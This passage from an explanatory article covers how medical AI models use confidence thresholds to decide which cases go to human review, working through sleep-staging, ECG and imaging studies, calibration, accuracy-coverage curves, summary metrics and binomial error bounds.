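| Healthy | 34 | 0.74 | 0.67 (0.50–0.89) |
| Disordered breathing | 266 | 0.71 | 0.68 (0.62–0.77) |
| Isolated symptoms | 206 | 0.70 | 0.64 (0.57–0.76) |
| Movement disorders | 52 | 0.63 | 0.54 (0.37–0.79) |
| Findings from daytime studies | 23 | 0.62 | 0.62 (0.36–0.93) |
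| Insomnia | 83 | 0.58 | 0.59 (0.47–0.78) |

For patients scored by physicians from the training pool, the correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.74 in the four diagnostic groups large enough to test. The correlation of 0.63 with κ in the Parkinson's study is well within the range found in Bern. Two separate research groups using different confidence scores and patients thus found a relationship of similar strength. Many of the intervals are too wide to show whether confidence works better for one diagnosis than another.

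Within a single patient's night, U-Sleep's confidence was typically about 0.2 higher on the epochs it got right than on those it got wrong. The night that Bechny and colleagues chose as an illustration shows a much larger gap, with confidence of 0.87 on correct epochs and 0.41 on incorrect ones. On most nights, confidence would show a physician less clearly where the errors are.

Confidence can also be informative when the model has no EEG. In *Sleep Stage Classification During CPAP Therapy from CPAP-Airflow and Wearable Fingertip Signals*, Chen, Husain and colleagues (2026) studied 32 patients using a CPAP machine, which treats sleep apnea by blowing air through a mask. One network used the airflow, and another used pulse, oxygen and movement from a fingertip sensor. The researchers averaged the two networks' probabilities to distinguish wake, REM and all other sleep.

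| Confidence | Epochs | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 199 | 0.377 | 0.337 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 1,004 | 0.460 | 0.430 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2,498 | 0.548 | 0.530 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 2,142 | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 2,109 | 0.749 | 0.714 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2,076 | 0.850 | 0.819 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 6,340 | 0.977 | 0.917 |

Accuracy rises with confidence at every step but is always 2 to 7 percentage points lower. Chen and colleagues write that predictions with a mean confidence below 0.6 were generally right less than half the time, and suggest that software flag them for review. Overall, the epochs below 0.6 were right about half the time, and accuracy was 0.53 in the band just below that cut-off. Chen and colleagues call this close to random guessing, although a random choice among three answers would be right only a third of the time.

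These figures describe 30-second epochs. They support having a technician review particular parts of a night, but they don't show that a whole night with a mean confidence below 0.6 is scored with less than 50% accuracy. With 32 patients, the study is also too small to establish a cut-off for other clinics.

### When the experts disagree with each other

So far, a poor night has meant one on which the model disagreed with the person who scored it, but another scorer might have produced a different κ. To find out how much this matters, Strøm and colleagues asked a second person to rescore 31 nights without seeing the first scorer's stages or the model's. They chose 21 nights on which κ between the model and the first scorer was below 0.6, and ten with κ spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9.

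| κ between | 21 nights with low initial κ | 10 nights with higher initial κ |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer and model | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| First and second scorers | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Second scorer and model | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Model and both scorers, on epochs where the scorers agreed | 0.69 | 0.84 |

On the 21 difficult nights, the model agreed with each person slightly better than the two people agreed with each other, which suggests the recordings were ambiguous. But ambiguity wasn't the only problem, because even on epochs where both people chose the same stage, the model did worse on these nights than on the other ten (last row).

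The way the researchers chose the nights affects the comparison. A night can have a low κ partly because it is hard and partly because the first scorer made unusual choices. A new scorer is unlikely to make the same choices, so κ should rise somewhat even if the model and the night stay the same. This regression toward the mean may explain the rise from 0.52 to 0.55.

Strøm and colleagues use the same explanation for the fall from 0.75 to 0.65 on the other ten nights, but it fits less well there because those nights started at about the study average, so there was little reason to expect a fall. The score more likely fell because the second person had somewhat different scoring habits, especially in N3. The model's F1 score for N3 on these nights was 0.81 against the first scorer and 0.54 against the second. The first scorer had partly labeled the recordings used to train the model, so the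 model may have learned some of that scorer's habits. This explanation is still a guess because it rests on only ten nights.

The two nights with a κ of 0.26 and 0.32 show that a poor result can depend on the scorer. When a second person rescored them, κ rose by 0.24 and 0.23, to roughly 0.5 and 0.55. The model's moderate confidence fit the second result better than the first. Since the researchers picked these nights for their very low κ, some rise was likely anyway. A better test would choose nights by the model's confidence and then measure how well two people agree on them.

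### How often experts are unanimous

Experts on larger panels often disagree about which sleep stage to assign. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, collected 95 nights that several experts had already scored. All the experts chose the same stage in 46% of epochs with six scorers, 38% with nine and 32% with twelve.

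The percentage falls partly because one dissenting vote is enough to break unanimity, and a larger panel has more chances to produce one. The researchers found that the share of unanimous epochs closely followed a simple curve:

percentage of unanimous epochs = 98 × (number of scorers)^−0.44

That gives about 72% for two scorers and 24% for twenty-four. If eleven people score an epoch as N2 and one scores it as N1, it counts as a disagreement, although few would call it a hard case. So the 32% figure doesn't mean that the other 68% of epochs are hard to score.

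The amount of ambiguity also depends on the patient. Bakker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two experienced technologists repeatedly scored 56 nights. Epochs that could reasonably receive more than one stage made up from 3% to 76% of a night, averaging 28%.

Agreement also depends on which expert scores the recording. Among the nine scorers, κ between two people ranged from 0.46 to 0.79. In all three groups of nights, the best agreement was between people from the same center and the worst was between people from different centers. A model may therefore have a low κ because the local technician follows different conventions from those in its training data. The model's confidence won't reflect this if its training data never included the technician's conventions.

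A model can, however, learn how experts tend to divide. Suppose its training data contain many similar epochs, of which experts labeled 60% N3 and 40% N2. U-Sleep's training penalizes it by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's stage. If it gives N3 probability q and N2 the rest, the average penalty is:

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.6. The model does best by reproducing the split, even if each epoch has only one expert's label. A confidence of 0.6 is correct because a randomly chosen expert would choose N3 60% of the time. More training would justify a higher confidence only if the model found some detail that explained why the experts chose differently.

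Bakker and colleagues found that Somnolyzer, a commercial sleep-staging program, came close to this. They compared its probability for each stage with the share of experts who chose that stage. The agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and above 0.8 on every one of the 95 nights. It was highest for REM, at 0.96 to 0.97, and lowest for N1, at 0.72 to 0.74. Most of the authors work for Philips, which makes Somnolyzer. Nearly all of the program's training nights had three scorers, so its training data included expert disagreements about the same epoch. A model trained with one scorer per night may not match a panel as closely.

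### Grey areas

A close match over a whole night doesn't guarantee that the model is uncertain at the same moments as the experts. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, examined this in 50 people who recorded their own sleep at home. Ten technologists from seven centers scored every night. The researchers calculated uncertainty for each epoch as:

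U = 1 − (p₁² + … + p₅²)

Each p is the share of technologists who chose a given stage or, for the model, the probability it assigned to that stage. U is the chance that two stages drawn at random with these probabilities would differ. The researchers called an epoch a grey area if U was above 0.6.

This rule is strict because an epoch can be a grey area only if at least three stages receive votes. If five technologists choose N2 and five choose N3, the epoch doesn't count even though the panel is evenly split, because U is only 0.5. A split of five, three and two gives a U of 0.62, which is high enough to count.

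The model's grey areas included 54% of the technologists' grey areas among epochs that no technologist had marked as uncertain, and 61% among epochs that at least one had marked. The model also had many more grey areas, a median of 10.3% of a night compared with 2.4% for the technologists. On a typical night of 1,000 epochs, that would be about 103 for the model and 24 for the technologists, with perhaps 13 to 15 in common, compared with two or three by chance. So the model detected real ambiguity, but about seven out of eight of its grey areas were epochs on which the panel was less divided.

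Rusanen and colleagues suggest that the model was less certain because it had trained on standard hospital recordings, while the home recordings used electrodes on the forehead. The technologists may also have looked more certain than they were, because each of them corrected stages suggested by the same software. Ten people scoring without those suggestions might have disagreed more often.

An epoch can be worth checking even when experts largely agree on it, because the model may still be wrong. Rusanen and colleagues compared the model with the majority choice of five technologists on another 56 nights, recorded from people with sleep apnea. The 40% of epochs the model was most uncertain about contained more than 80% of its mismatches with the majority. The model's uncertainty therefore identified its own errors better than it identified the epochs that most divided experts.

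### Ambiguous recordings and failing models

Low confidence alone doesn't show whether a recording is ambiguous or whether the model is failing on one that experts would find clear. Rusanen and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't separate uncertainty due to poor data from uncertainty due to disagreement among scorers.

In an ambiguous epoch, a second reader may not improve the answer. Suppose 60% of experts would choose N3 and 40% would choose N2. A model that answers N3 agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. If a technician replaces that answer, the technician has a 60% chance of choosing N3 and a 40% chance of choosing N2. The chance of agreeing with another expert is then:

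0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The technician does slightly worse than the model because the model always picks the more popular stage. This may help explain why, on the 21 difficult nights, U-Sleep agreed with both people better than they agreed with each other. Bakker and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the nights with six scorers, where κ with the majority of the panel was 0.78 for Somnolyzer and 0.69 for the average technologist.

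The result is different when the model fails on a clear epoch. Suppose 95% of experts would choose REM, but the model answers wake with a confidence of 0.5 because the patient is moving. Its answer would match at most 5% of experts. A technician's answer would match another expert's about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so one competent reader is enough to correct the mistake.

A second reader can show how much the result of an ambiguous night depends on who scores it. If two people find very different amounts of REM, the physician should know that before making a diagnosis. Another option is to report the model's uncertainty directly. If 100 epochs of 30 seconds each have a probability of 0.6 for N3 and 0.4 for N2, choosing the likelier stage each time gives 50 minutes of N3 and no N2. Adding up the probabilities gives 30 minutes of N3 and 20 of N2. Bakker and colleagues point out that,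 when the probabilities match the experts' votes, these totals equal the average times the experts would have reported.

To learn which problem is more common, a clinic could have two technicians independently score a sample of its low-confidence nights. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model is probably wrong. On eight of the 31 nights rescored in the U-Sleep study, the two scorers agreed with each other more than the first scorer agreed with the model. A technician's corrections were most likely to help on those nights.

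## How a threshold trades coverage for accuracy

A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence ranks cases well, raises accuracy on the cases that remain. A clinic can measure this tradeoff by trying every threshold on recordings that experts have already labeled.

### Building the curve from ten recordings

Each threshold gives one value for coverage and one for selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold gives the accuracy-coverage curve. Many papers instead plot selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy, and call the result a risk-coverage curve.

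Suppose a model decides whether each of ten ECG recordings shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a cardiologist has labeled all ten. The table lists the recordings in order of the model's confidence, highest first. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold to keep that recording and all those above it.

| Confidence | Model's answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Best possible | Gap (points) |
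|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.94 | Right | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25 |
| 0.86 | Right | 50% | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 83% | 100% | 17 |
| 0.77 | Right | 70% | 86% | 100% | 14 |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 0.62 | Right | 90% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

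Without a threshold, the model is right on seven of the ten recordings, or 70%. A threshold of 0.80 keeps six recordings, and the model is right on five of them, so coverage is 60% and accuracy is 83%. A threshold of 0.91 keeps three, and the model is right on all of them, so coverage falls to 30% and accuracy rises to 100%.

A stricter threshold can also lower accuracy. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.88 cuts coverage from 70% to 40% and accuracy from 86% to 75%, because the error made at 0.90 confidence is now one of four answers instead of one of seven.

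The share of cases a model must withhold to reach a given accuracy varies widely between tasks. Rabanser measured this share for image classifiers trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The noise also lowers accuracy. With mild privacy protection and the largest softmax probability as confidence, a classifier of clothing pictures had to withhold 17% of cases to match the accuracy of a model trained without the noise. A classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles had to withhold 71%. Under the strictest protection, the clothing classifier had to withhold 35%, and the animal and vehicle classifier couldn't match its noise-free counterpart at any coverage.

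### The best curve a model could have

The "best possible" column shows the perfect-ordering bound, the curve of a model that makes the same errors but gives every right answer more confidence than every wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy on all cases and c is coverage, then:

- best accuracy = 1, when c ≤ a
- best accuracy = a / c, when c > a

Such a model accepts all its right answers first, so it makes no errors until coverage reaches a, the share of all cases it gets right. Every answer it accepts after that is wrong, so at a higher coverage c, its accuracy on the accepted cases is a/c.

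At 70% coverage, a perfect ordering would place the seven right answers above the threshold, giving 100% accuracy. The model in the example accepts six right answers and one wrong one, so its accuracy is 86%, 14 points lower. At 90% coverage the two accuracies are equal, because the only recording withheld is one the model got wrong.

### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap at any coverage is no larger than the sum of five terms:

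gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + shift and other practical faults

**Label noise** is disagreement that no model could predict from the recording, such as a split among experts between N2 and N3. It can produce a large gap even when the model is not at fault. Suppose the best possible answer matches the expert on 95% of epochs in the easier half of a night and on 70% in the harder half. Overall accuracy is 82.5%, so the bound at 80% coverage is 100%. But a model that always gives the best answer and withholds only hard epochs would reach (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70) / 0.8, or about 86%.

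To isolate this term, Rabanser and Papernot generated points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and blurred them into each other by increasing amounts. The curve dropped as the overlap grew. In a collection of photographs labeled by several people, the curve also dropped on the ones they disagreed about most.

**Model limits** are errors that a better model would avoid. For example, a sleep-staging model that receives no eye-movement channel may confuse REM with wake on epochs that a technician with the full recording finds easy. On the crescents, a model limited to a straight boundary between the classes had a larger gap than a small neural network that could curve it. In a test with photographs of 100 kinds of objects, Rabanser reports that the area between the curve and the bound was 0.086 for a small network and 0.033 and 0.031 for two larger ones.

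Part of that drop may follow from accuracy alone. If confidence ranks cases randomly, selective accuracy equals the model's overall accuracy, a, at every coverage, and the area of the gap is −a ln a. That area is 0.25 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%, even though neither model's confidence helps identify its errors.

**Ranking error** arises when the model accepts the wrong cases. An ECG model might give a confidence of 0.95 to strips it misreads because a loose lead produces what looks like an irregular rhythm, and 0.85 to clean strips it reads correctly. Ranking error equals the model's average chance of being right on the share c of cases where that chance is highest, minus its average chance of being right on the cases it accepts. It is zero when the two sets are the same.

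Rabanser and Papernot looked for ranking error by training a small second network to predict, from the first network's internal values, which answers were wrong. If it predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible. On the 100-object photographs, the second network was clearly better than an ordinary network's confidence but almost no better than an ensemble's. The second network in Bern also ranked sleep epochs better than the softmax maximum did, which is evidence that U-Sleep's own confidence has some ranking error.

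**Sampling error** comes from measuring the curve on a limited number of recordings. If one more of the seven recordings accepted at 70% coverage had been wrong, accuracy would have been 71% instead of 86%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of test recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. Coverage also has sampling error. A clinic that sets a threshold to accept 70% of 100 test recordings can expect coverage on new recordings of the same kind to differ by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or nearly 5 percentage points.

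**Shift** would affect a clinic that sets its threshold on laboratory recordings and then uses it for patients who record their sleep at home with forehead electrodes. To imitate such changes, Rabanser and Papernot rotated, stretched and moved the crescents after training, added blur, noise and artificial weather to photographs, and tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from a different hospital system. The gap widened as the changes grew more severe. For the photographs, Rabanser reports an area of 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the worst level of damage. The last term of the formula also covers incomplete training and smaller faults, such as many cases sharing the same rounded score.

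A clinic can't use the formula to divide a measured gap into five shares, because the sum is only an upper limit and one error can count under several terms. In the ten-recording example, the gap at 70% coverage comes entirely from the wrong answer at 0.90 confidence. If the cardiologist reviewed that recording and found a rhythm that experts would dispute, the clinic would need a second reader. A clear rhythm that the model missed would call for a better model, and a noisy strip that should have had low confidence would call for a better confidence score.

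### Recalibrating the scores

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort cases into bins by confidence, take the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here b is a bin, n_b is the number of cases in it and n is the total number of cases. In the ten-recording example, the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds four recordings with a mean confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.75. ECE is 0.25 with bins 0.1 wide but falls to 0.10 with bins 0.25 wide, because overconfidence and underconfidence then cancel within a bin. ECE is steadier with more cases, but it still depends on the choice of bins. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for images, uses 15 bins, while *Calibrated selective prediction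 using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) uses ten. ECE values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce ECE. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose the temperature T using labeled cases that the model did not train on. A T above 1 brings the raw scores closer together and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. The model's answers stay the same because the largest raw score remains the largest.

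With only two possible answers, as in the ECG example, temperature scaling can't change the order of the cases. At T = 2, the ten confidences fall from an average of 0.80 to 0.69, close to the model's accuracy of 0.70. The accuracy-coverage curve doesn't move at all, since the same recordings still come first. But a fixed threshold now gives a very different result:

| | Before scaling | After scaling, T = 2 |
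|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Sixth-highest confidence | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.80 | 60% | 10% |
| Threshold equivalent to the old 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy at 60% coverage | 83% | 83% |

If a software update recalibrates the model and the clinic leaves its threshold at 0.80, technicians will suddenly receive nine recordings out of ten instead of four. The clinic can undo this by moving the threshold to 0.67. (A temperature that suits one hospital may also be wrong for another.)

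With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change how recordings rank by confidence. An example from Rabanser and Papernot also applies to a model choosing among three sleep stages. In one epoch, the leading stage's raw score is 1 above each of the other two. In another, it is 0.1 above the second stage and 3 above the third. The first epoch has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at T = 3 (0.428 against 0.411). Raising the temperature brings both lower stages' probabilities closer to the leader's in the first epoch, while in the second epoch the second stage was already nearly level with the leader and could move only slightly closer.

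Such swaps happen only when scores are close, so they rarely matter much. For the small network in the test with 100 kinds of objects, Rabanser found that temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.008 but reduced the area of the gap only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five such networks had a higher ECE (0.019) than the scaled network but a much smaller gap (0.065). Some of the ensemble's advantage could come from more accurate answers rather than better ranking.

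Other corrections can damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces every score in a range with the same value. If it gave the top four recordings in the example the same score, no threshold could keep the three right answers and withhold the wrong one, so the clinic would lose the option of 30% coverage with no errors. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's raw score separately, can also reorder cases. Sadib and colleagues applied it to an ensemble that sorts thyroid nodules into benign and malignant, and ECE fell from 0.029 to 0.014. They found no clear change in how well disagreement among the networks ranked errors.

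### Summarizing the curve in one number

Researchers who compare many confidence scores usually reduce each curve to a single figure. The table applies four such figures to the ten recordings.

| Measure | Example | Same errors, perfect order | Same errors, random order (expected) | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) | 0.153 | 0.065 | 0.300 | Lower |
| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0 | 0.235 | Lower |
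| Area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.150 | Lower |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.76 | 1 | 0.5 | Higher |

AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so it improves with both accurate answers and good ranking of cases by confidence. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that it estimates the expected error rate at a randomly chosen target coverage. A clinic doesn't choose coverage at random and might never consider answering only 10% of cases, yet that level counts as much as 80%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also warns that AURC can change appreciably when researchers pool cases from several versions of a model, each scaled with its own temperature.

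Excess AURC is the model's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering. This difference is the average of the gap column in the first table. Excess AURC can still depend on the model's overall accuracy, although its inventors meant it to measure ranking alone. The random-order calculation above shows this dependence, and *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which it occurred.

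Traub and colleagues object to AURC mainly because it puts too much weight on a few confident errors. With ten recordings ranked by confidence, an error on the most confident one adds 0.293 to AURC, an error on the fourth adds 0.110, and an error on the tenth adds 0.010. Early errors add more because selective risk divides by the number of cases accepted, which is very small when only the most confident cases are included. In one case with real photographs, the method with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC, largely because of four confident errors out of 446 errors in all. Those four photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. Sleep recordings carry the same risk, because one scorer's unusual choice can look like a confident error by the model.

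AUGRC, which they propose instead, averages the share of all cases that the model both answers and gets wrong. At the threshold of 0.80, the ECG model makes one error among six answers, a selective risk of 17%. But only one of the ten patients receives a wrong automatic answer, so the generalized risk is 10%. The 17% applies to a patient whose recording the model has answered, and the 10% to any patient who arrives. With this measure, each step up the list costs the same: a wrong answer adds 0.005 in tenth place, 0.065 in fourth and 0.095 in first. AUGRC also follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

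AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

In the example, AUGRC is 0.238 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.045 = 0.095. The first term depends on ranking, and the second depends only on how many errors the model makes. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image collections, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the collections.

AUROC for detecting errors measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Because AUROC does not measure accuracy, a poor model whose mistakes are easy to spot can score higher than a good model whose few mistakes are subtle.

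### What a single figure can hide

A clinic cannot learn from any of these measures what will happen at its own threshold. Suppose a second ECG model also makes three errors on the ten recordings, but on those ranked sixth, seventh and ninth instead of fourth, eighth and tenth.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.134 |
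| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy at 70% coverage | 86% | 71% |

The two models score equally on two of the measures, but the second has a better AURC. A clinic that can check half its recordings should buy the second model, but one that can check only three in ten should buy the first.

In a study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, a new score similarly did better than plain entropy on average but had no clear advantage at 80% coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) measured the share of serious cases that a model called harmless, among the serious cases it answered. Averaged over all levels of coverage, this share was 19.7% with the new score, which was designed to detect confusion between harmless and serious grades, and 24.9% with entropy. At 80% coverage, it was 31.6% with the new score and 29.4% with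 entropy. That difference is within the margin of error, so entropy may not be better there.

AURC and the other three measures, as calculated here, treat a missed case of atrial fibrillation and a false alarm as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026), which studies language models whose errors vary in seriousness, proves that two systems can have identical AURC and excess AURC while one makes more harmful mistakes. Toure and Stephens compared two ways of withholding answers in another of their retinopathy tests, with a different version of the model. At 80% coverage, withholding by the largest probability gave 84.6% accuracy, and withholding by uncertainty about the serious grades gave 82.7%. But among the serious cases it answered, the model called 44% harmless under the first policy and 30% under the second. A clinic choosing by accuracy would have picked the policy that missed more patients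 in need of treatment.

A confidence measure that reduces the more serious errors may still not be the best choice if it adds to the review workload. In the thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues found that the softmax maximum ranked errors better than disagreement among networks, with an AURC of 0.031 against 0.045. At a nominal coverage of 80%, the system wrongly suggested no biopsy for 0.14% of malignant nodules with the softmax maximum and 0.39% with disagreement. But the softmax maximum sent slightly more images to a radiologist, 32.3% against 31.1%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped for both outcomes. Both review rates exceeded the 20% expected at 80% coverage because a second rule also withheld images with a middling probability of cancer.

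Some papers therefore report individual points on the curve as well as the areas. *ShiftGuard* gives the error rate at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, gives the coverage available at a chosen error rate, which is closer to how a clinic would state its needs. On the ten ECG recordings, a clinic that tolerates errors in up to 15% of automatic answers could let the model answer 70% of cases. If it tolerates only 10%, coverage drops to 30%.

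## Choosing a threshold and bounding its error rate

A clinic can base its threshold on the consequences of errors, the number of cases its staff can review, or the highest error rate it will accept. In each case, the error rate it measures on a limited set of recordings may be lower than the rate for future patients.

### Weighing errors against reviews

Chow's character-recognition system minimized expected loss, and the same reasoning gives a clinic its threshold. Suppose a review costs R, a wrong automatic answer costs E, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. An automatic answer then costs (1 − p) × E on average. The model should answer when this is no more than the cost of a review:

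(1 − p) × E ≤ R, or p ≥ 1 − R/E

If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If it is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. An ECG model may need both thresholds, because missing atrial fibrillation might be 20 times as bad as a review and a false alarm only 4 times as bad. An answer of "no fibrillation" would then need a probability of at least 0.95 to be accepted without review, and an answer of "fibrillation" at least 0.75.

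Chow's rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. In Chen and colleagues' study of CPAP patients, the group of epochs with the highest confidence had a mean confidence of 0.977 but an accuracy of 0.917. If each error carries a loss of 20, a clinic that trusted the confidence would expect an average loss of 0.023 × 20 = 0.46 per automatic answer, less than the loss for a review. The actual average would be 0.083 × 20 = 1.66, so reviewing all of these epochs would result in a lower loss.

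The formula also assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability e, the expected cost of a review is R + eE, and the threshold falls to 1 − R/E − e. A 5% reviewer error rate would lower it from 0.95 to 0.90. A single review may not be worthwhile for sleep epochs on which experts often disagree.

Costs are hard to set, and the results can depend heavily on them. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) used a classifier's probabilities and a table of costs to choose actions for patients with chest X-rays. With the original costs, their system recommended no action for 0.54% of abnormal X-rays. Halving the cost of that error raised the rate to 3.05%, while doubling it made almost no difference. When they added the option to refer a case, the system referred every patient at the lowest referral cost.

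### Reviewing a fixed share of cases

If a clinic's technicians can review 30% of recordings, the clinic can set the threshold at the confidence value that 70% of past recordings reach. This requires no cost estimates or expert labels, and the confidence scores don't need to be calibrated. The threshold then stays fixed, so the number of new recordings sent for review will vary from week to week.

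A confidence threshold works poorly if many cases have the same score, because it cannot separate them. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a language model that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. When they asked the model to write a probability, more than 60% of cases received either 1.0 or 0.95, and a threshold meant to accept half the cases fell inside one of these groups. When they instead had the model rate the evidence on a five-level scale and averaged the levels, weighted by the model's probability for each, all 551 cases received different scores.

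Sending a fixed share of cases for review doesn't guarantee a fixed error rate among the rest. Among the half of cases with the highest confidence scores, the same small model was right 98.9% of the time for seven common acute conditions and 96.7% of the time for four causes of acute abdominal pain. For cases from nine specialties, it was right only 55.5% of the time, even though the researchers judged those answers by a looser standard.

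### Setting a limit on errors

A clinic can instead set a maximum error rate and choose the threshold with the highest coverage that meets it. Under the perfect-ordering bound, a target accuracy is possible only if overall accuracy is at least the target multiplied by coverage. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, applied this check to systems that suggest rare diseases from a patient's findings. For 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, a system must be right on at least 5% of all cases. Eight small language models named the correct disease first in at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, so no confidence score could have met the target.

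Even when the target is achievable, a search for the best threshold tends to pick one that did well by chance. Suppose a clinic tries 20 different rules, each with a true error rate of 6%, and each rule accepts a separate set of 60 cases. The chance that any one rule makes no errors is 0.94⁶⁰, or 2.4%. The chance that at least one of the 20 makes no errors is 39%, and the clinic would probably choose that one. Thresholds on a single score accept many of the same cases, which makes a lucky result less likely but still possible. Qiu and colleagues found that searching for the highest coverage that met their accuracy target made thresholds fail much more often on new cases.

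The clinic should choose the threshold on one set of labeled recordings and measure the error rate on another. If it changes the threshold after seeing the result, it needs a third set to measure the new error rate. Reusing the same recordings is less of a problem when the threshold is based only on workload, because the clinic then chooses it without looking at which of the model's answers were right.

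### What no errors in 60 cases can show

Suppose the threshold accepts 60 new test recordings and the model is right on all of them. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁶⁰. At an error rate of 5%, that chance is still 4.6%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for r gives the upper bound:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The clinic can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the true error rate is below about 4.9%. This confidence level means that if many clinics ran such a test, at most 5% of them would calculate a bound that was too low.

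When a clinic observes some errors, the same reasoning leads to the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. This is the highest true error rate at which the clinic would still have a 5% chance of seeing that few errors or fewer.

| Accepted test cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
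| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A clinic needs 59 accepted cases without an error to show that the error rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%. Qiu and colleagues used the Wilson bound, an approximation that is slightly more lenient here and requires only 52 error-free cases for the 5% limit.

Their results show that a system can meet its target on the cases tested and still fail certification. For acute abdominal pain, the target was 95% accuracy, and each calibration set had 150 accepted cases. Five errors would give an accuracy of 96.7%, but the Wilson lower bound would be 93.3%, below the target. The model passed in 35 of 200 random divisions of the data. In the other 165, the researchers ran it five times per patient and tested the consensus diagnosis instead, which passed in 164. In seven of the 200 divisions, the system passed on the calibration cases but fell short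 of 95% on the remaining ones. For the nine-specialty cases, no version passed even with a target of 90%, so the procedure sent every case to a clinician.

### Correcting for many thresholds

A clinic can test several thresholds on the same recordings if it lists them in advance and makes each test stricter. It can then use any threshold that passes. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of a false claim equally among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25%, and the upper bound on the error rate after 60 cases without an error rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. A bound of 5% then requires 117 error-free cases instead of 59.

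Li and Yu applied this correction to several claims about each of many combinations of settings. In their study of skin lesions, the system made no serious errors on 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, a type of skin cancer. A single test would have bounded the error rate at 6.9%, but the corrected bound was 21.6%. For severe diabetic retinopathy, 65 cases without a serious error gave a corrected bound of 13.2%.

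The limit applies to the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, so thousands of normal images would not help meet it. The study had 366 severe chest X-ray cases, but certifying a 1% limit would have required 1,233 error-free severe cases with all the candidate settings, or 459 with only one.

### Conformal methods and average guarantees

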